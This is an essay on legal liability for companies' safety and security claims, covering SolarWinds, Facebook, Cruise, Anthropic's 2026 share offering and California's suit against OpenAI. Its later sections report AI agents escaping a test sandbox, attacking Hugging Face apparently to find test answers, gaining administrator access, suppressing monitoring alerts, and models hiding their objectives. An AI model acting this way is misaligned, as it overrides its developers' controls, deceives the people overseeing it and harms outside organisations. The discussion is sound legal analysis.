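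On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore shows which kinds of statement can lead to liability, but not whether SolarWinds lied.

### The claim that survived

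The SEC challenged five parts of the Security Statement, and Engelmayer focused on two, access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had written that it gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs and that it enforced the use of complex passwords. According to the SEC, the company routinely gave staff far more access than that and protected one server with the password "solarwinds123", which an outside researcher found exposed on the internet in 2019.

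SolarWinds argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors. Engelmayer answered that anyone could read a public website, including potential investors. He found the alleged misstatements "undeniably material" because SolarWinds sold software to organisations for which security was paramount. On scienter, Brown had promoted the Security Statement while writing and receiving internal warnings that contradicted it, and his knowledge counted against the company.

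The ruling matters for safety frameworks because developers can also say that they write them for regulators and the public. In an American securities case, that defense probably wouldn't help much if the statements were specific and the developer's business depended on them. Suppose a developer says in its framework that only 20 named employees can copy its model weights, while its security team complains in internal messages that hundreds can. That would closely resemble the claim that survived against SolarWinds. The developer would have a better argument that the statement wasn't material, at least if its customers bought the model for its abilities and paid little attention to how the weights were stored.

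Security executives who supported SolarWinds in court warned that employees would stop writing frank assessments if regulators could use them as evidence. The same could happen to AI safety teams, who look for failures in their own company's models. But the internal warnings hurt SolarWinds because they contradicted its website. A company that wants its staff to keep writing candidly can reduce its legal risk by correcting its website.

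### The claims that fell

The SEC had also relied on press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds and Brown praised the company's commitment to security. Engelmayer dismissed these as puffery. The claim based on the Security Statement involved the same hackers, weaknesses and security chief, but it survived because the statement described particular controls.

SolarWinds had warned investors in its SEC filings that hackers might get into its systems. The SEC called these warnings generic because the company knew about specific weaknesses. Engelmayer thought SolarWinds had set out the danger in "stark and dire terms" and did not have to list each flaw, partly because a detailed list could help attackers. AI developers could make a similar argument, often correctly, when they redact test results from a framework.

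The SEC argued that SolarWinds should at least have updated the warning in 2020, after two customers reported suspicious activity involving its software. But the company had not yet worked out what connected the two incidents, and the judge held that the existing warning was enough.

SolarWinds told investors about the breach in a filing on 14 December 2020, two days after learning of the malicious code. It wrote that the code could allow an attacker to compromise customers' servers. The SEC objected that SolarWinds already had evidence that this had happened. Judge Engelmayer held that the filing, read as a whole, conveyed how serious the attack was, and that the SEC was relying on "hindsight and speculation" about a company in the first days of an investigation. Investors seem to have understood how serious it was, since the share price fell by about 25% over the next two days, according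 to the SEC's own figures.

The SEC's claim about internal accounting controls would have changed the law most. Public companies must have accounting controls that allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that a software company's assets include its source code and networks, so poor passwords could violate the rule. Engelmayer rejected this argument because he read the statute as covering only financial accounting. He also rejected a related claim that SolarWinds lacked proper procedures for reporting incidents to the executives who decided what to disclose. The company had such procedures, and although staff misjudged the severity of two incidents while using them, he did not think those errors showed that the procedures were deficient.

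If the SEC had won on accounting controls, it could have punished a public company for weak security regardless of what the company had told investors. Without that theory, it has to show that the company made a misleading statement, so SolarWinds would have been much safer if it had never published its security statement. SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, but they can still choose how much detail to include.

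### The SEC drops the case

On 2 July 2025, the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve. No settlement followed, and on 20 November the SEC agreed to drop the whole case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agency did not explain what had changed.

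Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs, SolarWinds paid no penalty, and the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct. In its public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency wrote that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

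The July 2024 ruling still stands because the parties did not ask Engelmayer to withdraw it, but it is a weak precedent, since a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. SolarWinds maintained that the Security Statement was true, and in 2025 it asked him to rule in its favour on the evidence the two sides had gathered. The SEC dropped the case before he decided, so no appeal court will review the ruling and no jury will decide whether the statement was false.

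Lawyers can still cite the ruling for its reasoning, and a federal judge in Texas had already reached a similar result in 2022, letting shareholders sue SolarWinds over the same Security Statement. The company settled for $26 million, so the statement did cost it money, though the money went to investors and not to the government.

The withdrawal left the law unchanged, but it probably weakened the expectation that the SEC will bring such cases. The agency's leadership had changed in January 2025, and two commissioners now in the majority had publicly criticised its earlier cybersecurity cases. That makes it less likely that anyone will establish a breach.

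### Deception without intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has less to prove in deception cases than the SEC had against SolarWinds, because consumer protection law does not require it to show intent. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC also generally presumes that a company's express claims about its product matter to consumers. The FTC can therefore usually prove deception by showing that a company did not follow a privacy or security practice it had stated.

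The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1934, in *FTC v. Algoma Lumber*, when it upheld an order against mills that sold yellow pine as "California white pine". Justice Cardozo wrote that a seller should not keep the benefit of a misrepresentation, "however innocently made".

The FTC applied the same principle to Eli Lilly, a drug company that ran an email reminder service for people taking the antidepressant Prozac. Lilly had promised to protect subscribers' privacy, but in 2001 an employee sent all 669 of them a message that displayed everyone's email address. Although the disclosure was accidental, the FTC alleged that the promise was deceptive because Lilly had not trained and supervised its staff well enough to keep it.

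A sincere promise does not become a lie when the company later changes its mind, and the doctrine partly solves this problem. If a developer abandons its testing but leaves "we test every model" on its website, it is making a false claim about its current practice to everyone who reads the page. The FTC would not need to find out when or why the developer changed its mind.

It is less clear what a company loses. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money in court. Lilly paid the FTC nothing. Zoom also paid nothing when it settled in 2020, after telling users that it offered end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to their meetings. A first case usually ends in an order that the company must obey for 20 years, and breaking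 that order can be extremely expensive.

### Facebook's two orders

Facebook told users they could limit who saw their information, for example to their friends. In 2011, the FTC alleged that this was deceptive because apps those friends used could also collect the information. Facebook settled without a fine. The resulting order, which became final in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years.

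The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had started breaking the order within months. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed from its main privacy page a warning that friends' apps could receive a user's information, but it kept sharing the data. In April 2014, it announced that it would stop letting developers collect data about users' friends, but it told those with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some of the sharing went on until at least June 2018. It also alleged that Facebook often considered its own financial interest when deciding whether to act against developers who broke its rules.

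Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest privacy or data security penalty any authority had previously imposed. The FTC could demand so much because the law sets a maximum penalty for each violation of an order, $42,530 in 2019, and treats each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation. At that maximum, the agency would have needed about 118,000 violations to reach $5 billion, or only one for every 1,600 of the more than 185 million people in the United States and Canada who used Facebook every day. SB 53 has a much higher maximum but no such rule for counting violations, and the lack of one could matter more than the amount.

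People disagree about whether the penalty was large enough. It equalled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and MPR News' *FTC fines Facebook $5B, adds oversight for privacy mishaps* (2019) judged that it would not affect the company's finances much. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC approved the settlement 3–2, and Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenting commissioners, objected that it left Facebook's business model intact.

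The new order, which a court approved in 2020, also replaced general duties with much more specific ones.

| Subject | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| New products | Run a reasonable privacy programme | Review every new or changed product before launch and record the decision |
| Outside assessor | Reports every two years | Must gather its own evidence and not rely mainly on management's word; the FTC can remove it |
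| Data incidents | No specific duty to report | Report within 30 days if they compromise the data of 500 or more users |
| Chief executive | No personal duty | Certifies compliance every quarter and is personally liable for false certifications |

The stricter rules for the assessor addressed a weakness in the first order. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC reported in its assessment under that order that the controls in Facebook's privacy programme were working effectively. The assessment covered two years, including December 2015, when Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

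A similar order against an AI developer could turn a promise of "appropriate" safeguards into a duty to complete a named test before each release, keep the results and have an executive certify them. But the FTC needed two cases and seven years to get that far with Facebook, and the word "reasonable" in the first order was almost as open to argument as the original promise. A system in which serious penalties come only with the second offence is badly suited to a risk that could kill many people at once.

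An order doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had violated the second order too, which Meta disputed. The agency can also cancel its orders. In December 2025, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might hold back AI, it cancelled one against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews.

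### Reporting a breach in four days

In July 2023, three months before it sued SolarWinds, the SEC adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days and describe its nature, scope, timing and actual or likely effect on the business. The four days began when the company decided the incident was material, not when it discovered the incident. The company had to decide "without unreasonable delay", but it still had some control over when the four days began.

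For publicly traded AI developers, the rule covered some events that SB 53 does not, such as a theft of model weights that injures nobody. The developer might well have to tell its investors about the theft, because they would want to know that a rival could now have the company's most valuable asset.

Many of the first companies to report did so quickly but said little about the damage. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read the emails of some of its senior leaders. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations, but it had not yet determined whether its finances were likely to suffer. VF, the clothing company that owns Vans and The North Face, gave more detail in December 2023, when it reported that an attack was disrupting its orders and would have a material impact until it recovered. A month later, it added that the hackers had probably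 stolen data about 35.5 million customers.

A company's first report of a cyberattack can be unreliable. In February 2024, UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, reported an attack on its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare, and said it suspected hackers linked to a foreign state. It had not determined that the attack was likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attackers turned out to be a criminal gang. The attack cost the company about $3 billion that year and exposed data about roughly 190 million people.

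These companies may have been honest about how little they knew. Some reported before deciding that an incident was material, perhaps because they feared the SEC would accuse them of delay. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to disclose such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could tell which ones were material. A short deadline works well for alerting people to an incident, but they usually need a second report to learn how bad it was. The rule also required a second report when important facts were missing from the first.

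The 2023 rule did not replace the older ban on misleading investors. In October 2024, the SEC settled with four technology companies over what they had told investors after the SolarWinds hackers got into their systems. All four cases concerned statements from before the rule. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024), the SEC announcement as republished by the blogger Dissent, gives the penalties.

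| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails | They had also accessed at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Intrusions were a risk, in generic terms | Hackers had broken into its systems | $995,000 |
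| Mimecast | Hackers had attacked it and taken some code | What kind of code it was, and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed | $990,000 |

The SEC penalized only Unisys and Check Point for describing a known breach as a general risk. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed their breaches but left out details. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* notes that the SEC accused all four companies only of negligence. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the missing details were not material and that the agency was second-guessing victims of a crime.

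The Unisys settlement is easier to defend than the two settlements over omitted details. A company that knows it has been hacked misleads investors by warning that it could be, because they will assume it hasn't happened yet. SolarWinds had defeated a claim over its own risk factors three months earlier, but Engelmayer had found that the company did not yet understand what the warning signs meant, whereas Unisys allegedly knew about its intrusions.

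Facebook paid a much larger penalty for the same kind of wording. On top of its $5 billion settlement with the FTC, it agreed to pay the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that Cambridge Analytica already had. Shareholders sued over similar warnings, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, let them proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it. A publicly traded AI developer in California would run the same risk if it warned investors that a model "could" escape from a test environment when it knew that one already had.

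## What AI companies tell investors: Cruise, Tesla and Anthropic's share offering

Investors have sued over claims that an AI product was safe for the people around it, as well as over how companies protected data. The two best-known American suits over AI safety claims concern the robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Tesla's driver-assistance software. Both were securities fraud suits, so the investors had to show scienter. Anthropic's new shareholders can sue more easily because they bought in an initial public offering.

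### Cruise: "fully driverless" and "Level 4"

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued General Motors, Cruise and several executives that December. In March 2025, a federal judge in Michigan dismissed part of the suit and let the rest go ahead.

Executives had described the cars both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". Cruise argued that the two phrases meant the same thing, but the judge disagreed, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, so the claim based on that phrase failed. "Level 4" comes from an engineering standard, which gave the judge a definition to measure the cars against.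 A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, such as one city in good weather, and can reach a safe stop without a human taking over.

*2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that the claim survived because the judge found it hard to tell from the complaint alone whether the cars met the criteria. The New York Times had reported that remote staff intervened every few miles, but the standard allows some remote help, so deciding whether the cars met it requires evidence. An AI developer that tells investors its safeguards meet a defined "High standard" runs a similar risk. Even if the statement is true, the developer could have to prove it after years of litigation.

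The statements about the accident were more damaging. Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact, and did not mention that it had then dragged the pedestrian. The full account came out only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit. The judge found that Cruise's public statements differed enough from the regulatory record to support allegations of both falsity and scienter. In November 2024 Cruise also admitted filing a false report with federal safety officials and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

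### Tesla: "a fully attentive driver"

Tesla's investors had less success in court. They alleged that from 2019 to 2023 the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, exaggerated how safe and capable its driving software was and how soon it would drive without supervision. On 2 December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit.

The court judged Tesla on what it and Musk had actually said, though many listeners may have taken them to be claiming more. It found that Musk had said people drive more safely with the software's help, not that the software drives more safely than people. Tesla had also said that its cars still needed "a fully attentive driver".

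The investors failed to show scienter on the deadlines. In April 2019, for example, Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. But Tesla had warned investors that the technology was "highly complex" and "state-of-the-art", and the court held that these warnings undercut any inference that the missed deadlines were fraud. Any AI developer could easily copy such a warning. It would help a company that finished its safety tests late, but it should do little to protect one that claimed to have finished tests it never ran.

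Tesla was less successful against a regulator. Two weeks after the Ninth Circuit's decision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled consumers. The department did not have to prove fraudulent intent.

### Opinions, generic praise and forecasts

Companies can also protect themselves by presenting a claim as an opinion. In August 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against GitLab, which sells AI tools for software developers. Pao and colleagues attribute the result partly to GitLab's habit of writing "we believe", "we think" and "we feel", which the judge read as optimism rather than verifiable fact. The complaint also lacked detail. Three former employees alleged performance gaps but did not identify any feature that fell short.

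The Supreme Court limited this defence in *Omnicare* (2015), ruling that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. If a developer writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate", investors will probably assume somebody tested them.

A shareholder suit can also fail for lack of price impact, meaning that the company's statement did not affect the share price. Few shareholders can prove that they read a particular statement, so courts presume that a public statement influenced everyone who bought at the market price. The company can defeat that presumption by showing that there was no price impact. Investors then usually cannot sue as a group, and most individual losses are too small to justify a suit.

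Goldman Sachs won on this point after 13 years. It had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. In April 2010, the SEC alleged that Goldman had sold clients an investment without telling them that a hedge fund that helped design the investment was betting against it. Goldman's shares fell by about 13% that day. Shareholders argued that the earlier assurances had kept the price from falling sooner.

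In 2021, the Supreme Court told lower courts to compare the assurance with the bad news. If the assurance is generic and the news is specific, the news is less likely to have corrected the assurance, and the share price probably fell for another reason. Two years later, the federal appeals court in New York found the mismatch too great and decertified the class. Goldman had also pointed to 36 earlier days on which the press reported its conflicts and its shares hardly moved.

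Suppose a developer says "safety is our highest priority", and its shares fall by 20% when one of its models breaks into a hospital's network. If investors sued, the developer could argue, as Goldman did, that the statement was too generic to affect the share price. The investors would have a much stronger case if the developer had said that no model could reach the internet during testing.

Price impact is also harder to show for some developers than others. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a broken safety promise at its subsidiary Google DeepMind might barely move its shares. The effect may be easier to show for Anthropic, which sells little besides its models. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have had public shareholders for years, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq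 trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors who buy shares privately, as OpenAI's have, can also sue for securities fraud, but without a market price they would have to prove that they relied on the statement.

Since 1995, a safe harbour has protected listed companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, if the company labels them as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could make them wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Much of a safety framework is forward-looking, including most if-then clauses, so the safe harbour would often help a developer defend itself against shareholder suits. It does not cover statements about the present, and it would not stop the SEC from suing or California's attorney general from enforcing SB 53.

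Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour, so forecasts in their prospectuses are not automatically protected. Judges can still decide that specific warnings made such a forecast harmless.

### A share offering with fewer defences

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must give the SEC before selling shares to the public. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

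Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over material falsehoods in the registration statement, and they have to prove much less than in a fraud suit.

| | Securities fraud suit | Section 11 suit |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowing or reckless | Irrelevant for the company |
| Reliance | Presumed, unless the company disproves price impact | Generally not required |
| Silence | Only half-truths count | Leaving out facts that SEC rules require also counts |
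| Forecasts | Safe harbour applies | No safe harbour in an initial public offering |
| Who can sue | Investors who traded while the statement distorted the price | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |

The possible damages are far larger than any fine under SB 53. Section 11 measures an investor's loss from no higher than the offering price, here $83, so someone who bought at $97 and sold at $83 could recover nothing. If the price fell to $60, the loss would be up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion on all 980 million shares. Anthropic would owe less if it showed that something other than the falsehood caused the fall. Liability also depends on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect, so abandoning a safety practice in 2027 would not make the 2026 document false.

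### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". A court would probably call that puffery. The risk factors, the section where a company lists what could go wrong, are much more concrete. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

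*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the starkest passages from the filing. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some of its staff share the concern. Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

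A week later, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing was not candid because it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as routine and played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He takes the filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Length doesn't settle whether the filing was candid, since a reader can easily miss one sentence about human extinction among 69,800 words.

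### Do the warnings protect Anthropic?

These risk warnings should help Anthropic a lot against complaints from shareholders. Anthropic told investors that it might lose the ability to measure its models' alignment, so they will struggle to claim surprise if that happens. It also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). That warning makes a safety promise easier to keep, because investors will have little to complain about if Anthropic delays a model to finish its tests and the shares fall.

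But as the Unisys settlement showed, warning investors that something could happen protects a company only if it hasn't already happened. Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". It had disclosed escapes from test environments in the summer, so investors had probably heard that this could happen. The warning would be harder to defend if a more serious escape had occurred before 18 November and only Anthropic knew about it.

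The phrase "may imminently meet" would likewise be a half-truth if Anthropic had already met the definition by 18 November, and investors would not have to prove that anyone at the company realised it. Anthropic calls its safety policy voluntary and can rewrite it, but it has now made a factual claim to investors about its status under that policy. Its lawyers will presumably consider that claim before anyone changes the definition.

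Others could use the warnings as evidence against Anthropic. A victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also requires that the risk be foreseeable. The warnings would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that nobody foresaw a model hiding its objectives. But they add only limited evidence, because the company has discussed such dangers publicly for years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A victim would also have to show that Anthropic handled the danger carelessly.

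Saying less would probably have been riskier for Anthropic. Before the filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that a senior Anthropic alignment researcher had already described extreme dangers under his own name. If the company had played down those dangers, investors could have quoted its own employee against it.

### One risk, two audiences

A developer could report low risks from internal use of its models in the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires it to send California, while telling investors that those models might sabotage its safety research. A plaintiff would contrast the two statements, but both could be true, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly and a risk factor disclosed to investors describes what might happen, however unlikely.

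It is more dangerous for a company to do the reverse, alarming the regulator while reassuring investors. Pao and colleagues give the example of a developer whose official report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If its chief executive tells investors that the system covers all AI products customers build on those models, the report contradicts that claim. They advise companies to check investor statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully".

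A company can mislead investors in the same way by relying on a legal definition. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident. If a developer suffered such a theft but told investors it had had "no safety incidents", most would take those words in their ordinary sense and be misled. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would also let the attorney general act on a false claim about catastrophic risk in a prospectus or on an earnings call.

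New reporting duties may also make scienter easier to prove. A recent Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Executives who had received it could not easily deny knowing its contents. But federal law usually stops shareholders from demanding documents until a judge has refused to dismiss their case, so the case may be dismissed before they can see a summary that would have saved it. Cruise's investors, by contrast, could quote a regulatory record because the suspension of the company's permit had made the facts public.

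### Share value and public safety

Investor law protects the value of shares, not the safety of the public. A company that accurately tells investors its product might kill people has met its duty to them and may keep selling it. The SEC checks whether the disclosure is adequate but doesn't judge whether the product is safe to release. If a model helped someone kill 60 people and the share price held, shareholders would have no loss to claim. If the price fell and shareholders sued and won, Anthropic would pay them out of the same money it might owe the victims.

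Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, therefore calls for a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. SB 53's reports partly serve this purpose, though they have far less detail than a prospectus and carry much smaller penalties for errors.

Anthropic's shareholders do have one right that bears directly on safety. They can sue to enforce the company's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. To bring such a suit against a listed company under Delaware law, investors must together hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million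 worth, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares, which a charity or a pension fund could easily afford.

Such a lawsuit would be hard to win. Delaware's courts must accept the balance directors struck if they were well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Members of the public who own no shares cannot sue under this rule. Ordinary shareholders also cannot elect stricter directors on their own, because a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on the remaining seats.

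## California and others against OpenAI: safety assurances in court

People who don't own shares in an AI developer mostly depend on public officials to hold it to its statements about safety. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its assurances that it tested its models securely.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its most advanced models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. About 700 agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the test answers.

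### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public it had appropriate safeguards throughout development. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed to monitor its models robustly, to test them in sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage, and to keep experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

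Bonta calls these assurances misleading. He alleges that when OpenAI trains and tests experimental models, it deliberately leaves out or removes the protections that its public models have. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

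The assurance of constant oversight is easier to attack than the assurance of "appropriate" safeguards, because logs could show whether oversight was constant, while appropriateness is largely a matter of opinion. OpenAI has already admitted that it wasn't monitoring the model that broke out. For other tests, the parties might argue about what counts as oversight. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes METR's testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. OpenAI could call that constant oversight, though a reader might have assumed that a person was watching.

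The claim about sandboxes depends on what OpenAI knew. One escape doesn't show that OpenAI described its sandboxes inaccurately, but the company would struggle to defend the description if it repeated it after earlier escapes. The wording above is Bonta's paraphrase, so a judge will need OpenAI's exact words and their dates. In the SolarWinds case, such details determined that claims based on the description of particular security controls survived, while claims based on general praise did not.

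Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Breaking those policies matters legally if OpenAI told the public that it followed them, or if they are part of its framework under SB 53. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't identify the policies, so it is unclear which of these Bonta has in mind.

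### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures use the same definition, the state learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. That gap would show how much outsiders can miss when they rely on a company's voluntary disclosures, although the count alone doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

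Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of widely used code, public information websites and a foreign government's health records. Other agents allegedly obtained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta thinks the true number may be higher, and blames OpenAI for the uncertainty. His office announced a formal investigation in September and, at the end of the month, reported serving an investigative subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

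That is one side's account. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena, and less than seven weeks passed between the 30 September subpoena and the lawsuit. But the suit should make it harder for OpenAI to withhold material, because the state can now demand documents and testimony under a judge's supervision.

### OpenAI's reply

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He added that it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

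The first point is a fair complaint about priorities, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed escapes, but it is a weak legal defence. Bonta could also sue other developers if they made similar assurances and broke them, and it is easier to argue that a problem was foreseeable if the whole industry knew about it.

OpenAI's repairs may help it more, because courts issue injunctions to prevent future wrongs, and a company that has already fixed a problem can argue that it doesn't need an order. But Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in the autumn that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened after the July repairs, or could still happen, a judge would have more reason to intervene.

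Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He has yet to prove this, and no ruling in the case is publicly known. Defendants in California generally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal response was not due before mid-December.

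### How the Unfair Competition Law works

Bonta sued under two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and California's law of public nuisance. The UCL bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

"Unlawful" has the broadest reach. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court explained that violations of other laws are separately actionable under the UCL. A company that breaks a rule about product labels or wages, for example, can also face a UCL claim. This can make it possible to enforce a statute that has no enforcement clause, such as AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to summarise their training data. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects the attorney general to rely on the UCL to enforce that law.

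A practice can be "unfair" even if no other law forbids it. California's appeals courts disagree about how to judge unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others ask whether it goes against a policy found in existing law. Bonta could argue that running skilled hacking agents in a leaky sandbox is unfair regardless of what OpenAI told anyone. OpenAI could correctly reply that developers use such tests to discover dangerous abilities before release, but that wouldn't explain why the sandbox leaked.

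To show that OpenAI's conduct was "fraudulent", the state has to prove that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive them. Bonta therefore doesn't need to find a customer who chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's sandboxes.

California's allegations cover both OpenAI's conduct and its statements. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state's references to "deficient safety procedures" and "misleading statements to consumers and the public". If a judge decided that OpenAI's assurances were puffery, the claim about its procedures could still go ahead. A developer could therefore face such a claim even if it deleted every safety promise from its website. The SEC had no successful claim of this kind against SolarWinds.

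### Is a dangerous test a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. An official can ask a judge to order whoever is responsible to abate it, or remove the danger. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the complaint cites the risk that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions.

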